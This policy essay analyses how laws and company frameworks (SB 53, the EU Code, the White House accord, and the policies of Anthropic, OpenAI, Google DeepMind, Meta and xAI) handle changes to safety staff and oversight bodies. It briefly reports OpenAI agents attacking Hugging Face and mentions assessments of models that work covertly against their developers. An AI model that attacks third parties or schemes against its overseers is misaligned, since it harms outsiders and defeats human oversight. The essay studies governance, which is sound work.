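AB 1405 also bars an auditor from assigning anyone to an audit who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the audited company and had material responsibility for the subject of the audit. The rule keeps people from judging their own work. It also keeps members of a recently closed evaluation group off the audit team, though the auditor may interview them.

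The registry probably doesn't cover audits done only for Illinois, since auditors must list the California laws under which they work. An auditor who checked a framework for both states in one visit would need to register.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the administration's new name for AI. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the accord as one page of voluntary commitments, an approach the president called corporate "self-policing".

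According to the wording quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), each company agrees to four layers of checks:

1. internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended;
2. an internal team, which the company must "empower", to make sure that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems;
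3. an independent external auditor or evaluator to assess whether the controls work;
4. "an independent committee of the board of directors" to oversee the controls and receive reports from the internal teams and the outside auditors.

The accord is more specific about organisation than SB 53, because a company without an internal team or a board committee has plainly broken its promise. But it doesn't define "independent" or set a size for the team. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, it names no common auditor or single testing method. The accord also doesn't set how often audits should happen, so nobody can calculate how long a change might go unnoticed.

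Suppose a signatory sets up the committee in late 2026 and dissolves it a year later. The company would have broken its promise, since the committee is meant to keep receiving reports and making sure that problems are fixed. Yet the accord doesn't require the company to announce the change, form a new committee by a certain date or answer to any official. The internal team and the outside auditor would go on producing reports, perhaps for the chief executive whose decisions they were checking. The other signatories might notice, since they have all agreed to meet to develop safety standards, but those meetings are not a form of supervision.

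Other rules could still apply to the company's decision to dissolve the committee. If the company had described the committee in its SB 53 framework, it would have to amend the framework or be in breach. If it kept telling the public that an independent committee oversaw its controls, it would risk liability for a false statement. A company that left the committee out of its framework and stopped mentioning it would avoid both problems.

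The signatories accept that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". According to Crowell & Moring, a new federal Super Intelligence Force, announced on 4 October, is to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, around the beginning of February 2027.

A federal law based on the accord could also affect the Illinois audit. Illinois lets a developer comply by following a federal law, regulation or guidance document that the state has designated as equivalent. To qualify, the federal rule must include comparable requirements for incident reporting and independent audits. The accord doesn't require incident reporting, so it can't qualify as it stands.

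## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic, one of the six companies that signed the White House accord, has published its own rules on severe risks since September 2023. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, appears to be the version in force in December 2026. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' published terms, captured the policy page in October, when it was dated 14 August (*Self-Reported RSP Compliance Gaps*, 2026). That date may only reflect a Risk Report that Anthropic published in August.

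Anthropic calls the policy voluntary. For its legal duties under SB 53 and similar laws it has a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework.

### The officer, the board and the Trust

Anthropic must have a Responsible Scaling Officer, "a designated member of staff" responsible for carrying out the policy. The officer approves decisions to develop or deploy models, checks major contracts against the policy, proposes amendments, handles reports of non-compliance and settles questions of interpretation. The officer also oversees implementation, "including the allocation of sufficient resources". This makes one person responsible for safety staffing, which neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires.

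The policy doesn't specify who appoints the officer, who can remove them or how long they serve. This is a serious gap, because the officer and the chief executive jointly approve each of the company's risk assessments and decide what to do about the models. If the chief executive can replace the officer, the officer's approval is a weak check. The policy is stricter about outside reviewers, because Anthropic needs approval from its Long-Term Benefit Trust to select them. The trustees have no financial stake in the company and elect some of its directors.

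The board and the Trust usually receive these decisions after they are made. They must approve an assessment only when Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on a "marginal risk analysis", the argument that its models add relatively little to the risk that other developers already create. Anthropic must also brief the Trust regularly on training, tests, safeguards and risk analyses, but the listed topics don't include staffing or appointments.

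Staff can report possible breaches anonymously, either to the officer or to at least one executive who doesn't report to the officer. If the complaint is about the officer, at least one recipient must be a board member. The board receives quarterly updates on all reports, and prompt notice when Anthropic confirms a breach that involves a material safety risk. In those cases the company "may provide public notice" but isn't required to. Since February, staff have also been able to make informal inquiries about possible violations, according to Anthropic's (2026) log of policy updates. An evaluator could use this option to ask whether closing her team broke the policy.

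### What version 3 changed

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic had to test a model comprehensively if it had at least four times the "effective compute" of the last model tested that way, or if six months of improvements in fine-tuning and prompting had accumulated. Effective compute combines computing power with gains in training efficiency. The Responsible Scaling Officer could also order a comprehensive assessment at their discretion, even for an existing model.

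An officer who thought departures had undermined an old conclusion could have used that power, but its value would have been limited because the assessment measured only what a model could do. Version 3.4 has no such clause.

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy around Risk Reports. A Risk Report covers all of the company's publicly released models and its riskiest internal ones, and sets out their capabilities, the safeguards in place and the remaining risk. Anthropic undertakes to publish one every three to six months. It has amended the policy four times since:

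| Version | Effective in 2026 | Changes that affect oversight |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 24 February | Introduced Risk Reports, external review in some cases and a public list of safety goals |
| 3.1 | 2 April | Clarified how Anthropic uses internal feedback on Risk Reports |
| 3.2 | 29 April | Let the Trust request external reviews and approve the reviewers; required regular briefings |
| 3.3 | 26 May | Refined the rules for extra reports on individual models |
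| 3.4 | 8 July | Reduced the required readership of unredacted reports from all regular-clearance staff to at least 200 employees; let reports describe the company as of a date up to 30 days earlier |

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, published by the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund say they first reacted rather negatively to the rewritten policy, mainly because Anthropic had dropped its commitment to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place. They became more positive after a closer reading. They value the Risk Reports, particularly the coverage of internal models, and would rather a company be honest about its constraints than retain commitments it won't follow. They still worry that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact.

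The rewrite improved notification of internal changes but weakened the consequences of a bad assessment. Outsiders can now learn more about how Anthropic runs its safeguards. But if a Risk Report found that staff cuts had raised the risk, Anthropic wouldn't have to stop training or selling models, except in a few scenarios that depend on what its competitors are doing.

### When outsiders review a Risk Report

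Anthropic must arrange an external review when a report covers "highly capable" models and is so heavily redacted that readers couldn't judge its conclusions. A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the policy's threshold for automating AI research. Broadly, a model crosses this threshold if it could replace the company's research staff at a competitive cost, or if automation has contributed to doubling the pace of AI progress.

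It is unclear whether Anthropic now meets the first condition. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a prospectus amendment of 10 November in which the company determined that it had met the threshold, based on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, in the system card for its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had said that it didn't consider this model to have crossed the threshold. The review clause refers to models, so Anthropic could argue that a finding about the whole company doesn't trigger it. That reading would defeat much of the clause's purpose, because the faster pace that Anthropic expects is the reason for having outsiders check its reasoning.

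The Trust can request a review of all or part of any Risk Report without meeting either condition. If the trustees heard that Anthropic had closed an evaluation group, they could ask a reviewer whether the reasoning in the report still held. This is the closest the policy comes to letting someone other than management start a reassessment. The trustees would have to learn of the closure first, and the review could be private.

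An outside reviewer might find and publish a good deal. In November, for example, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR saw a private version of the report and, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), also interviewed staff for its wider study of research at the company. A reviewer who interviews staff has a fair chance of hearing that a team has closed.

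Publishing it could be harder. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. In the wider study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), it redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could disclose that redactions had affected its conclusions. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but said publishing the details could help other developers go faster. That reason would rarely apply to the closure of a safety team.

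### A new officer, or no officer

Anthropic doesn't have to announce a new Responsible Scaling Officer, but it did so in October 2024, when it published version 2.0 of the policy. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief science officer, took over from McCandlish, who remained chief technology officer. The company also said it was hiring a head of responsible scaling to coordinate the daily work.

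No rule appears to have required that announcement. SB 53 and the EU Code didn't exist yet, and the governance commitments summarised in version 2.2, seven months later, include maintaining the post but not announcing who holds it. The announcement was also easier to make because Anthropic was already explaining a new version of the policy to the public, which would not be the case for a resignation between versions.

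Anthropic doesn't appear to have announced another change of officer since then. But in November 2026, according to ETV Bharat, McCandlish wrote that he leads "much of our safety work" and promised a report on where the company stands against the policy. He didn't say whether he was the officer again, so Kaplan may still hold the post. The policy doesn't require Anthropic to clarify this.

Kaplan's appointment also shows that the officer can come from research leadership. Under the structure that the EU Code presumes sufficient, the executive who monitors risk processes doesn't also run research. Anthropic has signed the Code, so it would have to give the monitoring role to someone else or argue that its own arrangement works equally well.

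Leaving the post of Responsible Scaling Officer vacant has more consequences than replacing the officer, because the policy requires the post to exist. The officer must approve the next Risk Report, and only the chief executive and the officer can propose amendments to the policy. Anthropic would therefore need at least an acting officer within six months of its last report, but it wouldn't have to name that person in the next one.

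The board and the Trust would probably notice if the post of Responsible Scaling Officer fell vacant. An outside reviewer might too, since Anthropic has committed to commissioning a third-party check of its main procedural commitments about once a year, but the policy doesn't require it to publish the findings. If Anthropic's planned stock market listing goes ahead, US securities rules will require it to disclose within days the departure of certain top executives, such as the chief executive or chief financial officer. A change of Responsible Scaling Officer wouldn't usually qualify by itself.

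### A cut in safety staff

Losing safety staff doesn't require Anthropic to publish a new Risk Report. Outside the regular schedule, it must publish an analysis only when it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of determining that a model it uses internally poses significantly greater risks.

The next scheduled report might have to address the cut, though. When a Risk Report describes a safeguard, Anthropic commits to either keep to that description or "track and report noteworthy changes". The following report must discuss those changes and "their implications for the overall level of risk". The clause therefore combines a notification duty with a reassessment duty. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act has an equivalent for models already on sale.

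Whether the clause applies depends on what the previous report described. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, describes the company's review process before internal deployment and, in a long appendix, how it monitors its own use of its models. If Anthropic dismissed the staff who ran these processes and the work changed as a result, it would have to explain the change in the next report. Some of the monitoring is automated, so a smaller cut might leave the description accurate. Anthropic also decides for itself which changes are noteworthy.

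The public could wait about seven months to learn about an internal change. For example, if a Risk Report describes the company as of 15 July and comes out on 14 August, Anthropic may leave out a team closure on 16 July, since it doesn't promise complete coverage of later events. The next report is due by 14 February. That wait is much shorter than the worst case of 15 months under the Illinois audit. But ETV Bharat reports that METR found Anthropic is developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year ago, so its models could change a good deal in the meantime.

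Anthropic has voluntarily disclosed staffing changes when they were favorable. On 30 November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had moved dozens of technical employees to work on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others. *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur) reports that the first group came mainly from teams that train and run models. Amodei also delayed the training of the next model by at least six weeks, and said that no safety or security incident had prompted the decision.

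The policy did not require the announcement, and it would not require another if the same employees went back to training models next summer. Anthropic would have to mention their return in a Risk Report only if an earlier report had described safeguards that depended on those employees and those safeguards had changed noticeably.

Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could commit to minimum staffing or investment for the goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, the public list of safety goals that came with version 3.0. This could also work as a notification duty, because Anthropic already publishes changes to the goals, so lowering a staffing minimum on the list would leave a public record. For example, Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) lists a red-teaming goal (finding ways round the company's own safeguards) that it completed on 6 October and removed on 19 October.

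Anthropic might have good reason to lower it. The company met the red-teaming goal with an automated system, so it may now need fewer people for that work. The Roadmap's goals are "not hard commitments", so falling short would only do some harm to the company's reputation.

### Moving a decision right

Reassigning a decision requires amending the policy if the policy names who makes it. If Anthropic wanted the head of product to approve deployments instead of the officer, the chief executive and the officer would have to propose an amendment, and the board would have to approve it after consulting the Trust. Anthropic would then publish the new version, with a changelog listing the differences, on or before the day it took effect. SB 53 allows more time, giving a company 30 days to publish a material modification to the framework the law requires.

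In April 2026, version 3.2 of the policy gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust a say in who reviews Anthropic's Risk Reports, and the changelog recorded the change. Anthropic also published marked-up copies of versions 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3 showing each edit. It didn't list one for version 3.0, which was a complete rewrite, and the changelog entry for that version only refers readers to an explanation elsewhere.

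Many decision rights do not appear in the policy, so Anthropic could transfer them without amending it. These might include the power of an evaluation group's head to delay a release, or a particular committee's responsibility for the review before internal deployment. A transfer might still count as a noteworthy change in the next Risk Report if an earlier report had described the arrangement.

The officer could also change who makes a decision by interpreting the policy. The policy requires the officer to approve "relevant" development and deployment decisions, and the officer interprets what the policy means. If the officer decided that minor model updates weren't relevant, the product team would decide on those releases, without an amendment or changelog entry. The annual third-party check might catch this, but only if the reviewer questioned the interpretation.

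### Which document the law enforces

Anthropic deliberately separates the policy from its legal obligations. When Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0, it said the company addresses the requirements of SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU Code through public documents that include the Frontier Compliance Framework. According to a footnote, the policy uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, without adopting any law's definition, and separate compliance documents deal with the statutory terms.

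SB 53 requires a large developer to comply with the framework it publishes under that law, so Anthropic's compliance framework is the document California's attorney general can most easily enforce. If it commits Anthropic to keeping a Responsible Scaling Officer, abolishing the post without amending the framework would break the law. Promises that appear only in the voluntary policy don't have this protection, and they could include the Trust's power to request a review or the schedule for Risk Reports.

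Nathan Calvin of Encode regards this as a step backwards. thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reproduces a list of complaints in which Calvin calls the compliance framework a weaker alternative to the policy, with "no binding provisions whatsoever on internal deployments". Amodei replied with his own list, which included SB 53 among the company's costly stands for safety. A company can support a law and then promise little under it, so both points can be true.

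There is a reasonable case for using two documents. Anthropic amended its policy four times between April and July 2026, and it might have written more cautious promises if breaking them could lead to a penalty. Anthropic also says it wants to keep the policy focused on its most central safety measures. But the split makes its most detailed promises about oversight, including those that would reveal an internal change, the hardest to enforce.

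The voluntary policy may still have some legal force because its text arguably fits the legal definition of a framework, whatever Anthropic calls it. Anthropic would answer that it has published a different document to serve as its legal framework, and a court would probably agree.

SB 53's ban on misleading statements is a stronger basis for a case, because it also covers statements made outside the compliance framework. A Risk Report that falsely described Anthropic's monitoring could therefore violate the law, even though the report was voluntary. Investors could also sue if the prospectus materially misstated how Anthropic follows its policy.

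## The frameworks of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

OpenAI, like Anthropic, publishes one document about its own safety policy and another about its legal duties. The first, the voluntary *Preparedness Framework* (2025), covers three kinds of ability that could lead to thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research. If a model reaches the "High" level in one of these areas, OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. At the "Critical" level, it must also have them during development.

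OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* on 28 May. It serves as OpenAI's framework under SB 53 and as the public summary of the framework the company must give the EU AI Office. OpenAI (2026) described its older Preparedness Framework as the foundation for how it handles the most serious risks.

### The rewrite announced in August 2026

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, responded to the Hugging Face attack and to early evidence that the company's next model, Astra, might be Critical for cyberattacks. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, extending its monitoring and building in security safeguards earlier in development. The reported changes do not address who oversees OpenAI's models.

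OpenAI doesn't seem to have published the new version of its Preparedness Framework. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September, OpenAI wrote that it was still "working on a framework to codify these practices", meaning written safety arguments that it would require before continuing a large training run. The posts from 7 October to 9 November on its *Safety* page include a revised Model Spec, its document on how models should behave, but no new Preparedness Framework. Version 2, dated 15 April 2025, therefore still appears to be in force in December 2026.

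Part of that text is now wrong. OpenAI wrote in it that "we do not currently possess any models that have Critical levels of capability", and that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. On 1 September, OpenAI designated Astra as Critical for cybersecurity under the old text in *Path to Astra*. OpenAI had not promised to update the framework first, and it set out stronger safeguards for Astra in the same post. But a Critical designation, the most serious finding under the framework, did not lead to a prompt update, so a change of staff is unlikely to lead to one.

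OpenAI also commits to reviewing the framework at least once a year and "potentially" updating it. The first review of version 2 was due by 15 April 2026. The framework doesn't require OpenAI to publish the result, so outsiders couldn't tell a review that changed nothing from a review that never happened.

### Who sits on the Safety Advisory Group

The Safety Advisory Group is a committee of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. Before a release that the framework covers, the group reads a Capabilities Report, which contains the test results. For a model at the High level, it also reads a Safeguards Report, which describes the protections and the remaining risk. It can then recommend release, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose others. The group also decides whether the framework covers a model when this is unclear.

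The final decision belongs to what the framework calls "OpenAI Leadership", defined as the chief executive or a person the chief executive designates. Leadership also:

- appoints the members of the group and its chair;
- decides each year whether to reappoint them, since members serve one-year terms;
- provides the resources for carrying out the framework;
- may decide without the group, which "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'".

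OpenAI's chief executive chooses the advisers, can drop them after a year and can release a model against their advice. OpenAI says the short terms combine continuity with fresh perspectives, and having advisers who aren't also responsible for the decision has some merit. But an adviser who wants to stay on depends on the chief executive, whose plans she is meant to criticise. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer decides jointly with the chief executive but is no better protected from removal.

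The board's Safety and Security Committee can review Leadership's decisions and demand reports, and the board "may reverse a decision and/or mandate a revised course of action". Releases don't need the committee's advance approval. The committee is entitled to "visibility into processes", but the framework doesn't list events that management must report to it, so the directors may need to know what to ask.

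Under OpenAI's framework, the group is responsible for reviewing every deployment in scope. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), which OpenAI published on 18 November, says that the company's determinations "may be reviewed" with the group, which suggests that the group's role may be less regular than the framework implies. The weaker wording may only reflect the post's wider subject, since it also covers training and internal use, where the framework doesn't always require a review. There is no other public sign that the group has lost part of its role.

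### What happens when the group or the committee changes

The Preparedness Framework doesn't require OpenAI to notify anyone or reconsider past decisions when a member, the chair or a director on the committee leaves. It doesn't name the members, so the text stays accurate when they change. Leadership could replace the whole group in one day, and the old group's recommendations about models already on sale would stand.

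Abolishing the group would require a change to the Preparedness Framework. The group reviews proposed changes to the framework, so it would advise on its own abolition before Leadership decided. The framework sets no deadline for publishing a new version.

Three other clauses could lead OpenAI to reassess a model after an internal change. One covers a significant change in the "deployment conditions" of an existing model if it makes the earlier reports "no longer reasonably applicable". OpenAI's examples are allowing customers to fine-tune a model, releasing its parameters and adding significant new features. These all change what users can do with the model, so I doubt that OpenAI would read the clause to cover staff changes, such as closing a team that reviews misuse.

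The clause on failing safeguards is more useful. If OpenAI finds "reasonable evidence that our safeguards are not working as expected", it will check the information and review whether the safeguards are sufficient. One of its example safeguards is a team of human investigators who follow up suspected misuse, and it suggests measuring their work partly by whether they meet their targets for detecting and stopping misuse. If half the investigators left and the rest began to miss those targets, OpenAI would have the evidence that the clause requires. But the clause would apply only once performance dropped, which could be months after the departures, and only if someone was still measuring it.

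Employees can also raise concerns about violations of the framework "or about its implementation", and OpenAI promises to track and investigate possible non-compliance. Because Leadership is responsible for resources, an evaluator could complain that a cut in them had made the framework impossible to carry out. The framework doesn't require OpenAI to tell the public or a regulator what it finds.

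### The document written for California and Brussels

The Frontier Governance Framework is more explicit about updates. OpenAI commits to keeping it "up to date with OpenAI's policies and procedures" as they relate to SB 53 and the Code. OpenAI presents material updates to the Safety and Security Committee and to the board of OpenAI Ireland Limited, and publishes the changes and its reasons for them within 30 days.

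The document's section on responsibility makes OpenAI OpCo LLC answerable for compliance in the United States and OpenAI Ireland Limited in the EU, where the Irish company's directors oversee systemic risk. No individual executive is responsible for carrying out the framework as a whole. The section mentions specific posts only in listing who may propose an update: the Safety Advisory Group, the Head of Safety Systems, the Head of Preparedness, the Chief Information Security Officer, the Chief Compliance Officer, the General Counsel and executive leadership. The legal department then decides which updates the framework needs.

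If OpenAI abolished the post of Head of Preparedness, the list would be inaccurate, and OpenAI would have to edit it to keep its promise that the document stays current. But six other entries would remain, so OpenAI could argue that the edit wasn't material and didn't need a published justification. It would be harder to argue that abolishing the Safety Advisory Group was a minor change, because the group's recommendations also inform the conditions under which OpenAI's case for accepting a model's risks would lapse.

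OpenAI also reassesses the document at least once every 12 months. Its legal department considers factors such as changes in law, model capabilities, safeguards, industry incidents and best practice. This list is open-ended but does not include changes in OpenAI's own organisation, so a lawyer who worked only from it could miss the Code's "reasonable grounds" test, which still applies to OpenAI.

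The rules on Model Reports have a similar gap. OpenAI won't consider the six-monthly update necessary if the model's capabilities haven't materially changed, but the Code's exemption also requires the model's propensities and affordances to be unchanged. OpenAI's exemption is therefore slightly wider than the one it signed up to, though few internal changes would alter propensities or affordances.

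It is uncertain how much of the voluntary framework California can enforce. The newer document refers readers to Appendix B of the Preparedness Framework, which contains the rules on the Safety Advisory Group, for "additional detail about our deployment governance". If this reference makes the appendix part of OpenAI's SB 53 framework, OpenAI must follow those rules and publish a justification within 30 days of changing them materially. OpenAI could reply that it only pointed readers to background material. I think the state would have the better argument on deployment governance, because SB 53 requires a description of governance practices and the newer document contains little else on who makes release decisions. The answer will matter when the rewrite appears, because OpenAI could change the appendix without changing the newer document, which it calls its legal framework.

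The GPT-5.3-Codex complaint in February 2026 concerned the Preparedness Framework, because OpenAI hadn't yet published its newer framework. A similar complaint now would first have to address this question.

### The head of preparedness and the Mission Alignment team

OpenAI has described its safety organisation in more detail elsewhere than in its framework. In a February 2025 update on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) described a preparedness team that identified, forecast and quantified potential catastrophic risks. Version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, published two months later, doesn't mention that team or its head, so OpenAI could replace the head, leave the post empty or close the team without making the text inaccurate.

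OpenAI's head of preparedness job stood empty for about six months or more. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, who had led the work, moved to other roles at the company during 2025, and OpenAI named no successor that year. Sam Altman, the chief executive, advertised the job in late December. Dylan Scandinaro came from Anthropic to lead preparedness in February 2026, according to Adnkronos' *OpenAI scioglie il team che si occupa delle IA ribelli*. Outsiders learned of the gap from posts by the people involved and then from the recruitment, which OpenAI had little reason to keep quiet because it needed applicants.

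No public rule appears to have required OpenAI to disclose the vacancy or the appointment. The framework didn't mention the post, and SB 53 doesn't cover vacancies.

OpenAI also dissolved its Mission Alignment team early in 2026, and the press reported this in February. The team had worked on explaining the company's mission to staff and the public, so closing it probably didn't weaken any particular model's safeguards. OpenAI doesn't appear to have given an exact date, so the number of days between the closure and the press reports can't be calculated. Neither the Preparedness Framework nor SB 53 required an announcement. The team's leader, Josh Achiam, became chief futurist and had left the company by August.

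A vacancy for head of preparedness could matter to the next risk assessment, while closing a small team with no part in testing might matter very little. The two cases call for different treatment, but the rules that applied did not require OpenAI to disclose either.

### The reorganisation of summer 2026

On 11 July 2026, *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* (Chen, 2026) relayed a report that an executive in charge of both research and safety would replace Johannes Heidecke, the departing head of safety. OpenAI's agents began their attack on Hugging Face that same day, so the reorganisation wasn't a response to it.

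In August, Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* quoted Amelia Glaese as vice president of research and safety, presumably the combined post. If Glaese also monitors the risk processes, OpenAI no longer has the structure that is presumed sufficient under the EU Code and would have to show that its own arrangement is adequate. OpenAI may have assigned the monitoring to someone else, such as its Chief Compliance Officer.

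Glaese told reporters that training runs would have to meet the new safety requirements and that staff couldn't proceed with their work until the runs did. The arrangement has the advantage that an executive with authority over research can enforce such a rule directly, whereas a separate safety chief might have to persuade a colleague. The drawback is that every delay she imposed would also set back the research she oversees.

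The press reported Heidecke's departure at about the time it happened, but neither framework required OpenAI to announce it. The Frontier Governance Framework lists a Head of Safety Systems without naming the holder.

In mid-August, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team at the end of July and divided its work among existing teams. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* describes the change as part of OpenAI's preparations for a stock market listing. On 18 August, an OpenAI spokesperson said, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team", according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026).

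The two accounts agree about much of the new structure. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI preparedness team* that senior staff in separate teams are now responsible for areas such as biological risk and cyberattacks. OpenAI doesn't dispute this, and the spokesperson added that these research leaders all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. According to Adnkronos, Scandinaro stayed at OpenAI to work on AI systems that improve themselves.

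Constantin objects that no single team now sees the whole picture. OpenAI would presumably answer that Jain does. Whether she can depends on how many people she has comparing the separate findings, for example when a model's cyber skills could help it evade the safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI hasn't published that number, and its framework doesn't require it to.

If the change took effect on 31 July, the public learned of it about 17 days later, from a newspaper rather than from OpenAI. It is doubtful that OpenAI had a legal duty to publish it. SB 53 would have required publication only if OpenAI had materially modified its framework, and the deadline for a modification made on 31 July would have been 30 August. The Code might have required OpenAI to update the AI Office's copy of its full framework if the change had made it inaccurate, but that copy isn't public. ConductAtlas'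 *Change record* (2026), from 10 September, lists only formatting changes to the web page for the Frontier Governance Framework. The framework itself is a separate file linked from that page, so the record doesn't rule out a revision to it.

OpenAI's outside assessors may notice the next reorganisation sooner. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire will examine OpenAI's models and safeguards from inside the company. They can speak to the researchers and engineers responsible for the work, and could hear that a colleague's post had been cut. But the first assessments cover topics such as models that work covertly against their developers, and the reported plans don't include staffing.

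### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework relies on committees. In the February 2025 version, corporate bodies such as the Google DeepMind AGI Safety Council approved the response when a model came close to a dangerous capability. Like OpenAI's framework, that version named the bodies but not their members. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) announced the third version in September 2025, and the announcement is marked as last updated on 17 April 2026.

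The third version, as first published, provided for an update at least once a year, or sooner if Google had reason to believe that something had materially undermined the framework's adequacy or the company's adherence to it. This is close to the test in the EU Code, which Google has signed. It is wider than OpenAI's list of factors, because a reorganisation that left nobody to run the required tests would undermine adherence and so call for an update. Google would still decide for itself whether the test was met, and the outside review of its scheming safety case suggests that outsiders may know too little about its teams to check.

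### Meta

Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 left decisions about a model's risk to unnamed senior decision-makers. Meta expected to revise the framework as the technology and the company's understanding of the risks developed. This trigger is looser than a yearly date and concerns models more than the people who assess them.

In October 2025, press reports based on an internal memo described job cuts in the group that reviewed Meta's products for privacy and other regulatory risks. Meta had automated more of those reviews. The group mostly worked on legal compliance, so the cuts don't show that Meta weakened its assessment of catastrophic risks. The cuts became public through the press, and no rule required Meta to announce them. SB 53 wasn't yet in force, and it's unclear whether its framework rules would have covered that group.

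Meta hasn't signed the EU Code, so California's rules are the more definite check on the governance text in its framework, but their effect depends on how much Meta chooses to write there.

### xAI

xAI planned a different arrangement. In its draft framework of February 2025 it intended to designate "risk owners", each responsible for an area such as weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks. This is nearer to a responsible officer than a council is, because one person answers for each risk. But the draft didn't name the owners.

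xAI also promised to publish a revised version within three months. It missed that date and published the revision in August 2025, about three months late. Watchdog groups noticed because xAI had set a date that anyone could check. A promise to announce a new risk owner within 30 days would be harder to police, since outsiders wouldn't know when the 30 days had begun.

In January 2026, CNN reported that several members of xAI's small safety team, including its head of product safety, had left in the preceding weeks. They had announced their own departures on social media, and SB 53 didn't require xAI to report them. xAI appears to have published a separate framework for SB 53 at the end of 2025. It also signed the safety chapter of the EU Code, so its duties in Europe are closer to OpenAI's and Google's than to Meta's.

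| Developer | Officer or body named | Trigger for updating the framework | Notice of a staffing change | Notice of a change of officer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group, chief executive or designee, board committee; several posts in the legal document | Yearly review; for the legal document, also factors its lawyers consider | None | None |
| Google DeepMind | Councils, without their members (2025) | Yearly, or sooner if materially undermined (2025) | None known | None known |
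| Meta | Senior decision-makers, unnamed (2025) | Developments in the technology and its risks (2025) | None known | None known |
| xAI | Risk owners, unnamed (2025 draft) | Three-month deadline for the first revision; no later trigger known | None known | None known |

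## One reorganisation followed through every set of rules

Take an American developer with revenue above $500 million that sells its models in Europe, California and New York and has signed the EU Code. In the spring of 2027 it loses its head of safety, cuts its evaluators, moves them under the head of product, rewrites its framework and then releases a model. Because most of the answers depend on what the company had already written, the example needs a few more facts:

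- The company uses one framework for all three regimes. The framework makes a head of safety, an executive with no part in research or product, responsible for monitoring risk. It promises that an evaluation group outside the product organisation will test every model before release. It gives no names and no headcount.
- One model has been on sale since 1 October 2026. Its Model Report described the resources of a 40-person evaluation group.
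- The company last reviewed its framework in January 2027, so no yearly review falls due that spring.

### 1 March: the head of safety resigns

The head of safety leaves, and the company appoints no interim replacement. No rule requires the company to report the vacancy itself.

The post described in the company's framework still exists, but nobody is doing the monitoring. Under the Code, the AI Office could argue that this materially undermines the company's adherence to its framework, which would call for a Framework assessment under Measure 1.3. The company would reply that a vacancy of a few weeks isn't material, and would probably be right for the first week or two.

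The company also loses its easiest defence, the presumption in Measure 8.1, because that depends on at least one executive outside research and product holding the monitoring job, and none now does. Appointing someone such as the general counsel on an acting basis would probably fix this the same day.

A resignation triggers no clause in SB 53. In New York, her departure matters only if she was a contact in the company's disclosure statement. If she was the main contact, the company should renew the statement at once, and waiting until 31 March could cost it $30,000 in daily penalties.

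### 11 March: 40 evaluators become 18

The group loses 22 people, or 55% of its staff. None of the three regimes sets a minimum staffing level, so the cut does not clearly trigger a duty under any of them. The management bodies that oversee staffing under Measure 8.2 of the Code presumably approved the cut.

Under Measure 7.6, the company's duty to reopen the case for the model already on sale depends on whether that case relied on the group to keep retesting the model after release.

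The cut affects the model due in April more directly. The Code treats 20 business days as the minimum appropriate time for most evaluations. For a release on Thursday 15 April, the tests must begin by Thursday 18 March, or by Tuesday 16 March if Good Friday and Easter Monday don't count as business days. So 18 people have to start testing within a week of losing most of their colleagues, and they will get a new boss partway through.

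The AI Office might have learned of the smaller group from the older model's six-monthly update, which would be due on 1 April. But the company can skip that update because the model hasn't changed. The fact that a more capable model is coming in less than a month would also be enough.

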